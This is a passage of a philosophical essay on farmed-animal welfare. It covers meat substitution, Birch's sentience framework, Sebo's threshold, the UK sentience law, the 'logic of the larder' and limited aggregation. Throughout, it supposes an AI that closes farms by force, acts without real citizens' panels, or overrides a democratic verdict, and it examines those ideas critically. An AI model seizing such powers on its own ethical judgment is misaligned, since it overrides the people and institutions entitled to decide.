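
A campaign against one kind of meat can increase the number of animals that suffer if people switch to smaller animals, which each provide less food. Suppose someone replaces 20 kilograms of beef a year with the same weight of chicken, fish or shrimp. A beef animal yields roughly 250 kilograms of meat and bone, so the beef comes from less than a tenth of one animal. A chicken yields about 1.7 kilograms, so replacing the beef would take about 12 chickens. It would take about 44 fish, at the 2.2 per kilogram calculated from Compassion in World Farming's figures, or 1,000 shrimp at 20 grams each, though farmed shrimp vary a lot in size.

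| 20 kg of | Animals killed | Days of animal life | Days weighted by median range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 0.08 | 80 | 40 |
| Chicken | 12 | 570 | 190 |
| Farmed fish | 44 | 27,000 | 2,400 |
| Farmed shrimp | 1,000 | 190,000 | 5,900 |

The beef row includes a year of the mother cow's life for each calf and uses the pig's welfare range, since Rethink Priorities has no figure for cattle. The other rows use the number of animals alive for each one killed in a year, which includes those that die early. On these assumptions, swapping beef for chicken multiplies the weighted days of life by nearly five, and swapping it for shrimp by about 150. Counting by calories would widen the gap between beef and shrimp, because shrimp has less than half the calories of beef by weight. The table treats every day as equally bad relative to the animal's welfare range. A beef cow on grass may well have a better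 day than a chicken in a shed, which would make swapping beef for chicken even worse.

Americans have eaten less beef since the 1970s while their chicken consumption has more than doubled, though price and health worries probably explain more of that than concern for cows. The shift from beef to chicken is still worrying for any policy that starts with cattle, such as a tax on livestock emissions. Beef produces far more greenhouse gas per kilogram than chicken, so the tax would push people towards eating the smaller animal.

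Faunalytics' *How Many Fishes Are Slaughtered Annually?* points out that eating large fish affects far fewer individuals than eating small ones. Closing shrimp farms could lead buyers to switch to wild shrimp. Romero Waldhorn and Autric estimate that fishing boats catch about 25 trillion wild shrimp a year (6.5 to 66 trillion), mostly a species under two centimetres long that people grind into shrimp paste. An AI that wanted to reduce suffering by force would have to close fish and shrimp farms along with cattle farms, and probably restrict fishing, or it could easily increase suffering.

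Animal advocates disagree about how to weigh a pig's suffering against a shrimp's. The Anima International writer would be relieved to leave such questions to a "godlike superaltruist", so long as people had first taught it compassion for every creature that can suffer. That would give the AI a great deal of discretion, because how much weight it gave to shrimp would determine which farms it closed first and whether it acted beyond farms.

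### Birch's alternative to multiplying

Birch wants to take uncertain cases seriously without multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he proposes that officials ask whether an animal is a sentience candidate, an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

An animal is a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and the evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Birch thinks being unable to rule out sentience is too low a bar, since everything would meet it. An animal is an investigation priority if the evidence falls short but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions.

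He decides what counts as realistic by mapping the scientific disagreement. It ranges from theories on which sentience needs parts of the prefrontal cortex that only primates have to theories on which it needs only a structure like an insect's central complex, which performs some of the functions of a vertebrate's midbrain. He thinks policy should take everything in between seriously. It needn't take seriously theories that extend sentience to plants, or theories that require language, because people who lose their language after a brain injury and then recover can often describe vividly what they experienced.

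Octopuses easily qualify as candidates for sentience. An injured octopus scrapes at the wound with its beak, avoids the chamber where it was hurt, and prefers a chamber where it received a local anaesthetic. Insects are more puzzling, because they often go on feeding or mating after severe injuries. But they may still find other things aversive, such as heat, and bees have working memory and complex forms of learning that seem to go with conscious experience in humans. Birch counts adult insects, crabs, lobsters and octopuses as candidates, and insect larvae and the suborder of shrimp that includes the whiteleg as investigation priorities.

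From the species totals in Romero Waldhorn and Autric, about 92 per cent of the shrimp that farms kill belong to that suborder, and insect farms mostly kill larvae. So most animals in the two most numerous farmed groups weren't sentience candidates on the evidence Birch had in 2024. An expected-value calculation would still count both shrimp, at 3 per cent of the human range, and fish, at 9 per cent. Birch would instead put fish under a duty of precaution and fund research on the shrimp.

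Birch bases the duty on a principle he thinks almost everyone shares, that people ought not to cause gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people haven't taken proportionate steps to prevent it. Anyone who puts a candidate for sentience at risk without considering precautions is negligent. A citizens' panel then decides which precautions are proportionate by applying the four tests listed earlier, which Birch abbreviates as PARC.

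*Permissibility in principle* is the test of whether a measure could ever be acceptable. A measure fails if it breaks an absolute human right, including the rights to life and to freedom from torture, slavery and forced medical experiments. It also fails if people find it too far from their shared values, even if it is legal. Property isn't on the list of absolute rights, so buying up fish farms against their owners' will could pass.

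A measure is *adequate* if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no measure can, by as much as any permissible measure could. On a fish farm, stunning might be adequate if the main worry is a slow death in air or ice slurry, which is how most farmed fish die, but not if the main worry is conditions in the tanks.

*Reasonable necessity* rules out harms and costs beyond those needed for an adequate response. Birch's example is the European Union's 2018 ban on three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies. A ban on all pesticides would also have protected the bees, but at a far greater cost than that threat seemed to justify.

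For *consistency*, a panel considers whether the measure fits with how people treat comparable risks, for example whether there is any better reason than prejudice to protect shrimp less than chickens. The panel may break with past policy if it can explain why. The measure also should not create a new danger so serious that people would have to reverse it.

Birch suggests a panel of at least 150 people, drawn at random to match the population, who would meet for about six days and work in groups of 10 to 25. Officials would publish a shortlist of options in advance, and outside groups could add to it. Experts would estimate what each option would achieve, using agreed words for degrees of probability. The citizens would then decide what level of risk is acceptable and which burdens they could justify to the people who bear them. Birch leaves these decisions to citizens because they involve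 conflicts of value, and he sees no reason to think anyone is an expert in settling those. He would accept a panel's verdict as public policy even if it put no limit on the torture of octopuses, though he wouldn't follow it in his own life.

### Sebo's threshold

The philosopher Jeff Sebo sets a lower bar. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that people should give a being at least some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. In an earlier paper on AI systems, he and Robert Long used a one-in-a-thousand chance as a working threshold. People should consider the interests of any being that meets the threshold, but this doesn't make the being as important as a person. How much its interests count can depend on how likely it is to matter and how much it could feel.

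That standard includes whiteleg shrimp, fly larvae and probably nematodes, since Rethink Priorities' figures give a nematode an average chance of about 7 per cent of being sentient. Birch classes nematodes as investigation priorities. The difference matters most where evidence is thin. For Birch, an animal nobody has studied can't be a candidate yet, so the duty to protect it is postponed. Sebo's approach needs a probability even for that animal, though there may be little to base it on. In a joint review of the two books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say of consciousness research that "the methodologies are dubious", which is a problem for both philosophers but a bigger one for Sebo, because his approach needs a probability.

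Sebo's approach also brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. A threshold excludes the mugger, but anything above it can still dominate if the numbers are large enough. Sebo accepts that small animals and perhaps future AIs might together matter more than humans. He still allows people to put themselves first to some extent for now, partly because they have to look after themselves to help anyone else.

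### Crabs, lobsters and the UK's sentience law

Birch's approach has already influenced a law. In 2021 he led a team that reviewed over 300 scientific studies for the British government, which was deciding whether its new sentience law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team looked for eight kinds of evidence. Four were about the nervous system: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether it has brain regions that combine information, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to injury. The other four were about behaviour: weighing a threat against a reward, protecting or tending a wound, learning to avoid harm in ways that go beyond getting used to something, and seeking out painkillers when hurt.

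Octopuses met almost all of the criteria and true crabs met five. The evidence for lobsters and crayfish was weaker but still substantial. There was little evidence for whiteleg shrimp and their relatives, largely because few people had looked for it. The team recommended protecting all of them anyway, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimp and their kin), but not insects. The Act therefore recognises whiteleg shrimp as sentient, while Birch's later book classes them only as an investigation priority.

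Under the Act, a committee reports on whether ministers have paid due regard to a policy's effects on animals' welfare, and the minister has to reply in Parliament. The Act doesn't ban any way of keeping or killing an animal. When Birch finished his book, it was still legal to order a live lobster online and kill it at home with no training, and a British shrimp farm could advertise "high welfare standards" that nobody had published. Separate rules in England forbid causing animals, including invertebrates, avoidable suffering when killing them, so boiling a crab alive is arguably already illegal. Birch thought a prosecution unlikely because the wording is so unclear.

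The evidence against boiling crustaceans alive is fairly good. Recordings show intense activity in their nervous systems that lasts well over a minute in boiling water, and sometimes two and a half. Electrical stunning reduces this activity but doesn't reliably stop it, so Birch recommends stunning the animal, then destroying its brain with a blade or spike before boiling it. Switzerland and New Zealand already forbid boiling without stunning. In December 2025 the British government said in its animal welfare strategy for England that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill these animals. It promised guidance on better methods, as well as humane slaughter rules for farmed fish.

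### Stunning rules, licences or seizure

Most of Birch's proposals are of this kind. He would ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong dying. A company that wanted to farm an animal that has no welfare rules would need a licence, and would have to admit inspectors and pay for independent experts to write a code of practice. The experts could forbid eyestalk ablation, for instance, in which breeders cut off a female shrimp's eyestalk to make her spawn. He answers the complaint that this would stifle innovation by saying that some kinds deserve to be stifled.

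The only kind of farming he would ban outright is octopus farming. Octopuses are solitary, they injure each other and themselves when crowded, and a farm that gave each one its own interesting tank couldn't make money. He doesn't extend the ban to other new kinds of farm, because it would be inconsistent for people who accept chicken and pig farms with decent standards to forbid a shrimp farm that met the same ones. An abolitionist can also appeal to consistency, and argue that if conditions on chicken farms are as bad as the hours of pain suggest, those farms might have to close as well.

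So Birch's tests don't rule out abolition in advance. Compulsory purchase passes the first test, and adequacy could require it if no welfare rules reduced the suffering to an acceptable level. Reasonable necessity is the main obstacle, because a panel would have to conclude that better housing, slower-growing breeds and proper stunning weren't enough. A later section discusses how much force against people would be proportionate, but the first test already excludes killing farmers who resist, except perhaps where police could lawfully use lethal force anyway.

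The process is a bigger problem for a superintelligence than the tests are. It might claim to have perfectly simulated a panel of 150 citizens, heard every argument and got their verdict. Birch lets individuals with little time or money ask themselves what a panel would say, but he calls this a poor substitute and allows it only for people who can't hold a real panel, which a superintelligence could. He also argues, against the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that only actual conversations, not imaginary ones, can protect people from having experts' values imposed on them.

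Birch trusts panels of ordinary people because he thinks nobody has special access to ethical truth. If there are ethical truths and a superintelligence could discover them, the case for leaving the decision to such panels is weaker. But Birch also requires that the people burdened by a decision can understand its justification, so an argument that only a superintelligence could follow would not be enough. The AI would have to persuade them honestly, and if it could, it might not need force.

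His framework offers less guidance on what to do when a democracy keeps its factory farms after its panels have heard the evidence. He tells citizens to respect the verdict as policy and follow their own conscience in private. For a person, that might mean giving up meat and campaigning for another panel. The line between private conduct and public policy hardly exists for an agent that could close every farm in the world, and Birch didn't write with such an agent in mind.

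He doesn't object to an AI enforcer as such. A panel could vote to let an AI inspect fish farms and shut down those that broke the rules, with a date for reviewing the arrangement, since he wants the public to revisit decisions regularly. Sebo's threshold offers less protection against an AI that acts alone, because it covers which beings deserve consideration but not who should decide what to do for them. An AI could accept the threshold and still decide by itself that the fish farms had to close.

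## Whether animals lose by never being born

If an AI closed a chicken farm, the next flock would never hatch. The calculations so far count an animal that never exists as zero, so they leave out any loss to that flock. Some people think there is such a loss. If the chickens would have had good lives, closing the farm might deprive them of something, and ending farming might not be a gain.

The argument for this has three premises:

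1. Farmed animals exist only because people eat them, or their eggs and milk.
2. A good life is better than no life.
3. Farmed animals have good lives.

If all three premises are true, eating animals benefits them. People who make the argument often leave the third premise unstated, and its truth varies the most from farm to farm.

### From Stephen's pig to Zangwill's sheep

Leslie Stephen gave the best-known version of the argument that animals benefit from being bred for food in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896). He thought nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since there would be no pigs if everyone were Jewish. The pig dies early but gets a good sty and plenty of food every day, so Stephen, writing before factory farms, concluded that it "makes a good bargain of it".

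Henry Salt, a vegetarian campaigner, answered him the same year in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, where a pig protests that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for being given life. In *The Humanities of Diet* (1914), Salt named the argument "the logic of the larder" and mocked it as an imaginary choice in an imaginary state before birth.

He explained more fully in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923) that non-existence has no qualities, good or bad, so nobody can compare it with a life. He also thought the argument would excuse almost any treatment. In an 1883 debate in Parliament, Sir Herbert Maxwell had defended pigeon-shooting by saying that a pigeon would prefer living and being shot at to not living at all.

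The second objection is stronger than the first. If we can't compare a life with non-existence, it is hard to explain why people shouldn't breed an animal that would spend its whole life in agony. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer called it nonsense to suppose that creating a being could benefit it. He later became less sure, because most people think it is wrong to conceive a child they know will have a painful life.

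The philosopher Nick Zangwill later extended Stephen's argument in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat*. He argues that people and domesticated animals have a long relationship of mutual benefit, which obliges people to continue it by eating meat, much as adults owe care to the parents who raised them. His favourite example is New Zealand's sheep, which graze outdoors and would hardly exist if nobody ate them. If a sheep could suddenly talk and pleaded for its life, he would call it a free rider, because it had enjoyed the benefits of the practice and now refused to do its part.

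But the sheep never agreed to the deal and couldn't have left it, and we don't usually think that people owe their lives in return for benefits they had no chance to refuse. The duty Zangwill proposes also covers only animals whose lives are good overall. He guesses that at least 5 per cent of meat comes from kinder farms, so even if he is right, he may be defending only a small part of the farming an AI would want to end.

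### Creating an animal and killing it

McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, examines what he calls benign carnivorism, where farmers give animals contented lives, kill them painlessly and breed others to replace them. He agrees with Stephen that a good life is good *for* the animal that has it. But it can't be *better* for the animal than never existing, because "better" compares two conditions of the same individual, and an animal that never exists has no condition. Similarly, a life of unbroken agony is bad for a pig but not worse for it than never existing. McMahan can therefore condemn breeding pigs for misery without treating unborn pigs as individuals who already exist. Nobody has an interest in being created, so a farmer who stops breeding animals wrongs no one.

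A living animal, on the other hand, has something to lose. McMahan imagines one whose meat would give twenty people a meal each. Without it, each person would lose only the difference, for a few minutes, between a meal with meat and an equally well-cooked meal without it. The animal would lose several years of meals and whatever else it enjoys. McMahan discounts the animal's loss heavily, because animals have only weak psychological ties to their own futures, and still finds it larger. He also denies that farmers can justify killing an animal by having given it life, since the same reasoning would allow parents to kill their children.

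McMahan finds one variant hard to fault. Breeders might engineer animals to die, while still healthy, at the age when their meat tastes best, so that nobody had to kill them. Most people would be horrified by the human equivalent, in which people are engineered to die at fifty so that others can have their organs. McMahan can't say exactly what is wrong with the human case, which makes him less confident about the animal one.

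According to Singer's replaceability argument, a new life can make up for a killing. *Taking Life* (2011), a chapter by Singer reproduced by the National Humanities Center, explains that the argument assumes we can replace a killed animal with another whose life will be as pleasant as the first one's would have been. Singer applies the argument only to animals with no sense of themselves as having a future, so a chicken might be replaceable but a person is not. Some critics think he can't maintain this distinction. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, rejects Singer's reasons for thinking that such animals are replaceable and that persons are not, but he thinks some animals may still be replaceable.

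The replaceability argument also depends on whose welfare counts. Tatjana Višak argues in *Killing Happy Animals* that utilitarians can avoid its conclusion. If they count only animals that already exist or will exist whatever we decide, the replacement's pleasant life doesn't compensate for the killing, because that animal's existence depends on the decision. *Against Animal Replaceability* reaches a similar result on the grounds that the new animal's life is a consequence of killing *and then breeding*, so it can't justify the killing considered on its own. A farmer could answer that killing one animal makes room for the next, but he could also make room by buying another field.

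### The diner's defence

Meat-eaters might have a better excuse than farmers. In *The Diner's Defence*, Podgorski grants that animals have the same rights as people, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that buying meat causes farmers to breed and kill more of them. He still thinks buying some meat is permissible.

Podgorski starts with a human case. An oracle tells you that if you buy a chocolate bar, a chain of events will lead to the birth of a boy called Theodore. His parents will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. If you don't buy the bar, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks it would be permissible to buy it, and that Theodore would have no complaint against you but a serious one against his parents, who could have had him and treated him well.

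Podgorski argues that a diner who orders pork is in your position and the farmer is in the parents'. The farmer could have bred the pig and given it a better life, while the diner could only have prevented its existence. This argument works only if extra demand leads farmers to breed more animals instead of treating existing ones worse, which is plausible for animals that live a few weeks or months on a fixed schedule. It also requires that the pig's life be worth living.

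The defence doesn't protect farms from an AI with power over them, because the AI, unlike a diner, could stop a farmer from mistreating a pig that already exists. At most, Podgorski's argument gives the AI a reason to use force against farmers but not their customers.

### Three views of who counts

Philosophers disagree about how to count lives whose existence depends on our choices, and an example shows how much this matters. Suppose an animal on a good pasture farm has a life worth +6 to it by the time the farmer kills it, and would enjoy another +4 if the farmer let it live. An animal on a factory farm has a life worth −6 to it. Eating either animal is worth +1 to people.

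On the *total view*, every life counts, including lives that our choice creates. On the strict *person-affecting view*, the only individuals who count are those who will exist whatever we choose. The *asymmetry* is a compromise that matches most people's intuitions. It holds that a life's misery is a reason not to create it, but a life's happiness is not a reason to create it.

| View | Breed a pasture animal | Breed a factory animal | Kill a pasture animal and replace it |
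|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 + 1 = +7 | −6 + 1 = −5 | −4 + 1 + 6 = +3 |
| Person-affecting | 0 + 1 = +1 | 0 + 1 = +1 | −4 + 1 + 0 = −3 |
| Asymmetry | 0 + 1 = +1 | −6 + 1 = −5 | −4 + 1 + 0 = −3 |

The larder argument succeeds only on the total view, and then only for the pasture animal. The person-affecting view has an ugly result in the middle column, where breeding an animal for misery comes out slightly good because its misery doesn't count until the animal exists. The asymmetry avoids this, but McMahan says he knows of no satisfactory explanation for why misery is a reason not to create someone when happiness isn't a reason to create them.

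The +1 for people also depends on someone killing the animal, which on the last two views does more harm than good. Farmers who accepted the last column would therefore have nothing to gain from breeding the animal.

### Which farmed animals have lives worth living

The argument also works only if the animals' lives are good, and many people who disagree about eating meat agree that this matters. The central question of *Is Eating Meat A Net Harm?*, a joint essay by a vegetarian and a meat-eater (David G and Froolow, 2019), is whether factory-farmed lives are worth living.

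Podgorski thinks that a caged hen's life isn't remotely worth living. He considers beef cattle the farmed animals most likely to have lives worth living. A typical American beef animal spends about seven months grazing and most of the rest of its life in a feedlot, and it suffers badly during branding, dehorning, castration, transport and slaughter. The animal scientist Temple Grandin judges such lives to be worth living, while Podgorski says only that a case can be made for that view. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood has rated farmed animals' lives from −10 to 10, where a negative score means the animal would be better off dead. He gives beef cattle 6, dairy cows 4, meat chickens −1, and pigs and caged hens −5.

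The pain estimates allow a rough check on whether the birds' lives contain more good than bad. A meat chicken has about 320 waking hours without recorded pain. On the earlier scale, where a chicken's best possible moment is +0.5 and hurtful pain is −0.1, those hours would have to average about +0.14 to make up for the pain. That seems unlikely for a lame bird in a crowded shed, but it isn't absurd. A caged hen who is awake for sixteen hours a day would need her pain-free hours to average about +0.46, which is close to the maximum.

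Free-range hens are much harder to judge. Most of a caged hen's pain comes from having nowhere to nest or forage, so a hen who can do both would need her pain-free hours to average only about +0.07 to make up for her pain. That figure assumes life outside adds no new harms, but free-range hens also face predators, parasites and pecking from other hens. Some of them probably have lives worth living, though I don't expect people to agree on which.

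### The wild animals that farms displace

Farms take up land where wild animals would otherwise live, so breeding cattle may reduce the total number of animals. Feeding crops to livestock takes more farmland than feeding the crops directly to people. Farmland also supports less life than the forest it often replaces. Cultivated land produces about 650 grams of plant carbon per square metre a year, compared with 1,250 for temperate forest and 2,000 for tropical rainforest. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore shouldn't be satisfied with a pasture full of sheep, because the same land and money could support far more animals.

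This reply assumes that wild animals have good lives. Most of them are insects and other small invertebrates, many of which die soon after hatching. If their lives are mostly bad, clearing a forest for cattle feed prevents a great deal of suffering, which gives a new argument for animal farming. Sittler, in *How should vegetarians actually live?*, points out that vegetarians who want fewer farmed animals because those animals' lives are bad should apply the same principle to wild animals, whose suffering would then dominate their concerns.

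Nobody yet knows whether animals would lose overall if animal farming ended. An animal that dies young still spends most of its short life not dying, and insects may feel nothing. The result also depends on which land farmers would give up, since temperate grassland produces about as much plant growth as cropland does. Whether farming raises or lowers the number of animals depends on which ones we count. If we count only birds and mammals, chicken farming increases the total because the sheds hold so many birds, while producing other kinds of meat reduces it.

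### What an impartial enforcer could conclude

An AI that closed the world's farms would have to decide what to do with the land. It might let forest return or keep the land as it was without the livestock, and if insects count, that choice could matter more than closing the farms. Uncertainty about wild animals is therefore a reason to plan land use carefully, but a weak reason to keep hens in cages, because the cages take up very little land.

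For caged hens, the three views lead to nearly the same policy. On the total view and the asymmetry, the AI should stop farmers from breeding them. On the person-affecting view, it has no objection to the breeding, but the hens count once they hatch, and protecting them from then on would require opening the cages anyway. The case of meat chickens is less clear, because their lives may be only slightly worse than not existing, and switching to slower-growing breeds might be enough to make those lives good.

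The views differ on good pasture farms. On the total view, an AI that closed one would be destroying something valuable, and it might even have a reason to make people keep more sheep. On the other two views, the unborn lambs lose nothing, but killing the living ones is still wrong. In the example, the killing scores +3 on the total view and −3 on each of the others, so its expected score would be zero for an AI that was 50 per cent confident in the total view. If the AI split the rest of its confidence equally between the other two views, breeding the factory animal would still score −3.5. It would therefore have a substantial case against the cages but no case for using force against the pasture farm.

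## Whether the suffering of many animals can outweigh the claims of one person

By the earlier calculation, factory farms do nearly five times as much harm as good at the median weight for a chicken. That figure adds up the pain of 23 billion animals, but each animal feels only its own share. Many philosophers think that modest harms spread over many separate lives can't outweigh one very serious harm to another individual. If they are right, a person who would lose enough from the end of farming might have a claim that no number of hens could outweigh.

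### Adding up everything, or nothing

Under full aggregation, any harm can outweigh any other if enough individuals suffer it. In 1997 the philosopher Alastair Norcross asked whether you should save one person's life or cure a mild headache for a very large number of people. Most people would save the life, whatever the number. Norcross rejects that intuition (Lohmar 2025, *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*). He points out that people already accept similar trades. A lower speed limit would save lives every year, but few people think governments are obliged to impose one, even though most drivers would lose only a little time.

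There is also an argument by small steps, which Eggel and Martin discuss in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*. Perhaps you should save 1,000 people from a broken leg rather than one from paralysis, and a million people from a migraine rather than 1,000 from a broken leg. If you would save the one from paralysis rather than the million from migraine, your preferences are circular. Eggel and Martin reply, following David Lefkowitz, that harms add up only against others of roughly similar seriousness. Each step compares harms that are close enough for numbers to count, but paralysis and migraine are too far apart.

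The best-known case against adding up different people's complaints comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, with a crushed hand and painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if they wait until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

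If we apply this reasoning everywhere, we should always satisfy the strongest individual claim and ignore the numbers. Tomlin (2017) calls this position "Anti-Aggregation" in *On Limited Aggregation*. It is hard to accept in full, since it implies that we should save one person from death rather than a billion from permanent paralysis. Scanlon himself thinks numbers can count when the harms are close enough in seriousness.

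People usually cite the case of Jones to defend an individual against a crowd. It supports the farmer against the hens if the farmer would lose more than any one hen suffers. But if a hen takes Jones's place in the transmitter room and the viewers are people who like eggs, the same reasoning favours the hen.

### Voorhoeve's procedure

Limited aggregation is a compromise, on which smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. As a procedure, it goes like this:

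1. List everyone whose well-being depends on the choice. Each of them has a claim, and claims compete only if you can't satisfy them all.
2. Rate each claim. It is stronger the more the individual stands to gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
3. Compare each claim, one to one, with the strongest claim competing against it. If it is too weak by comparison, discard it as irrelevant.
4. Add up the claims that remain, counting stronger ones for more, and choose the side with the larger total.

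The conclusion depends on what "too weak" means in step 3. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes that a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person with the weaker claim, caring about themselves as much as morality permits, could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on preventing that rather than on curing a stranger's fatal illness, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death, and even a billion of them count for nothing against it.

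Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, in which 64 per cent gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent would save the life in both cases, and 4 per cent thought enough people could outweigh the life in both. He admits that the sample probably over-represents people interested in the question.

He designed the procedure to help health services choose which natural ailments to treat, and all his claimants are human. Farming is different because the diner's benefit comes from harming the hen. If that difference matters, it weakens the diner's claim.

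### Three claims against a caged hen's

In the units of the earlier sum, a caged hen's pain over about a year of laying comes to 0.019 at the median weight. A person would suffer as much in 680 hours of disabling pain, or about six weeks of waking time. The human figures in this table are rough assumptions, meant only as illustration.

| Human claim | Strength in units | Caged hens with the same total |
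|---|---|---|
| A diner gains 0.01 all year from eating animal products | 0.01 | Half a hen |
| A farmer loses a livelihood and is worse off by 0.1 for five years | 0.5 | 26 |
| A herder's child dies of malnutrition and loses 60 years at 0.2 above neutral | 12 | 620 |

The hen's claim is about twice as strong as the diner's, even though her pain comes from egg farming alone and his gain covers every animal product. She is also much worse off than he is, which strengthens her claim further, so even an AI that refused to aggregate claims would side with her. Aggregating would not reverse this, because there is nearly one laying hen alive for every person. The diners' claims may not even be relevant. Eggel and Martin class a reduced choice of foods as a trivial interest, and hold that no number of trivial human interests can outweigh serious animal ones.

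The farmer has a much stronger claim. On these assumptions, losing a livelihood is 26 times as bad as a hen's year in a cage, and a strict anti-aggregationist would side with the farmer against every hen in the world. On Voorhoeve's test, though, the hen's claim is probably relevant, since a person could reasonably refuse to endure six weeks of disabling pain to save a stranger's job, in which case the number of hens counts. If ten people live off a farm with 37,500 hens, there are 3,750 hens per livelihood, far more than the 26 needed to match the farmer's loss.

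The kind of livelihood matters too. Eggel and Martin treat crops that farmers grow for their own subsistence as a serious interest, but they hold in *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks* (2022) that a mainly economic threat to people weighs comparatively little against animals' lives and well-being. Compensation would weaken the farmer's claim further. If an AI could close the cages and leave the farmer no worse off, the two claims wouldn't conflict.

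A single hen's claim plainly loses to that of the herder's child. Whether many hens' claims also lose depends on whether six weeks of disabling pain is relevant to a death. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, treats even a lost finger as irrelevant, and many people would rather endure six weeks of pain than lose a finger. By that standard, no number of hens can outweigh the child. But few people blame someone who refuses to give a stranger a kidney, though donating also causes only weeks of pain. This suggests that the hens' claims might just count, and if they do, 620 hens would be enough. Eggel and Martin think serious animal interests can sometimes outweigh human lives when the animals are far more numerous, and they mention a ratio of 1,000 to 1 as an illustration. Limited aggregation therefore doesn't guarantee safety even for people with the gravest claims.

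But a herder's child lives on the family's few goats and cattle, which graze outdoors, not on eggs from caged hens. The hens' claims conflict with the child's only if the choice is between keeping all animal farming and ending all of it. In that case the child's claim could make the hens' claims irrelevant, and one hungry family's need would be enough to keep the whole egg industry open. An AI that could close cage farms and leave herds alone would have no good reason to treat the two as one decision.

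### Moral status and small animals

Some people, including Kagan, think an animal's pain counts for less than an equal human pain. If a hen's pain counts for half as much, her claim is about as strong as the diner's. If it counts for a tenth as much, the diner's claim is five times as strong as the hen's, and it takes about 260 hens to match the farmer's claim, still a small fraction of 3,750.

When the discount is applied matters more than how large it is. Eggel and Martin also assume, for the sake of argument, that animals have lower status, but they first sort interests into trivial and serious ones and apply the discount only within each category. The hen's pain remains a serious interest, so it outweighs the diner's interest however low her status is. But if her pain is discounted before we ask whether it is relevant, a large enough discount removes her from the calculation. With full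 aggregation, reducing the weight of hens' claims shrinks their total gradually, but with limited aggregation the total can fall from billions of claims to nothing when the weight crosses a line, and nobody has said exactly where that line is.

Smaller animals are closer to that line. If a farmed shrimp is as badly off, relative to its welfare range, as the animals in the earlier sum, five months of its life amount to about 0.0006 units. That is a fifteenth of a diner's yearly claim, which might be enough to count against it, but less than a seven-hundredth of the farmer's. An AI using Voorhoeve's procedure might therefore weigh the claims of shrimp against those of people who like to eat them, but not against those of people who farm them.

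Lohmar objects to dismissing animals in this way. He imagines a species that can feel so much more than we can that our largest benefits are tiny compared with its own. If tiny benefits never counted, we should save one of these creatures rather than any number of humans, which seems clearly wrong. He proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large either in absolute terms or compared with what its recipient can feel. An insect's whole life would then count for something even against a person's life, but a headache still wouldn't.

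His examples are animals with less than a thousandth of the human range, and he calls his conclusion very preliminary. If he is right, the herder's child has less protection than limited aggregation seemed to offer. But we should be slow to adopt the opposite rule, which would ignore comparatively tiny benefits. Lohmar notes that future AIs might be able to feel far more than people, and under that rule their claims could make all of ours irrelevant.

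### One meal or a lifetime of meals

A caged hen takes about two days to lay the eggs for a two-egg breakfast. By the figures above, and assuming the diner eats three meals a day, the hen's pain over those two days is more than ten times what the diner gains from the meal, so that gain cannot justify the cage.

Abolition would be permanent, though, so a diner could say that they would lose a lifetime of meals. A gain of 0.01 units a year for sixty years comes to 0.6 units, which is slightly more than the farmer's loss and about 31 times one hen's claim. Anyone who thinks a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its rival would then disregard every hen's claim.

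But the harm to animals also adds up, since sixty years of one person's eating takes about 170 years of animal life on factory farms, and the total harm is still nearly five times the benefit. Adding up the meals strengthens the diner's claim because one person gets them all, while the suffering is divided among animals that each live briefly. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick describes a person who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can do it only where a cow is standing. Each swing smashes a cow's head, and every day there is a different cow. Few people would think a lifetime of these swings easier to justify than one.

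Voorhoeve's test doesn't clearly favour the diner either. A defender might point out that few of us think it's forbidden to spend money on restaurants all our lives when it could relieve a stranger's agony. But the restaurant-goer didn't cause that agony, whereas someone who buys eggs from caged hens is paying for hens to be caged.

### Different rules for animals and people

All these methods weigh people and animals on the same scale. Nozick, a philosopher best known for defending individual rights against the state, considered using different rules for people and animals. He called the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, we may sacrifice an animal if others gain more than the animal loses, but we may not sacrifice a person for others' benefit, or may do so only under far stricter conditions and never for animals.

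The argument for abolition treats whether factory farming is wrong and whether anyone may harm a person to stop it as one question. A view that applies utilitarianism to animals but forbids harming people for the greater good would separate them. At the median weight, factory farming would be wrong because it fails the utilitarian test for animals. Nozick thought that the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat doesn't justify it. But nobody would be allowed to harm a person to stop factory farming, however many hens the farms held.

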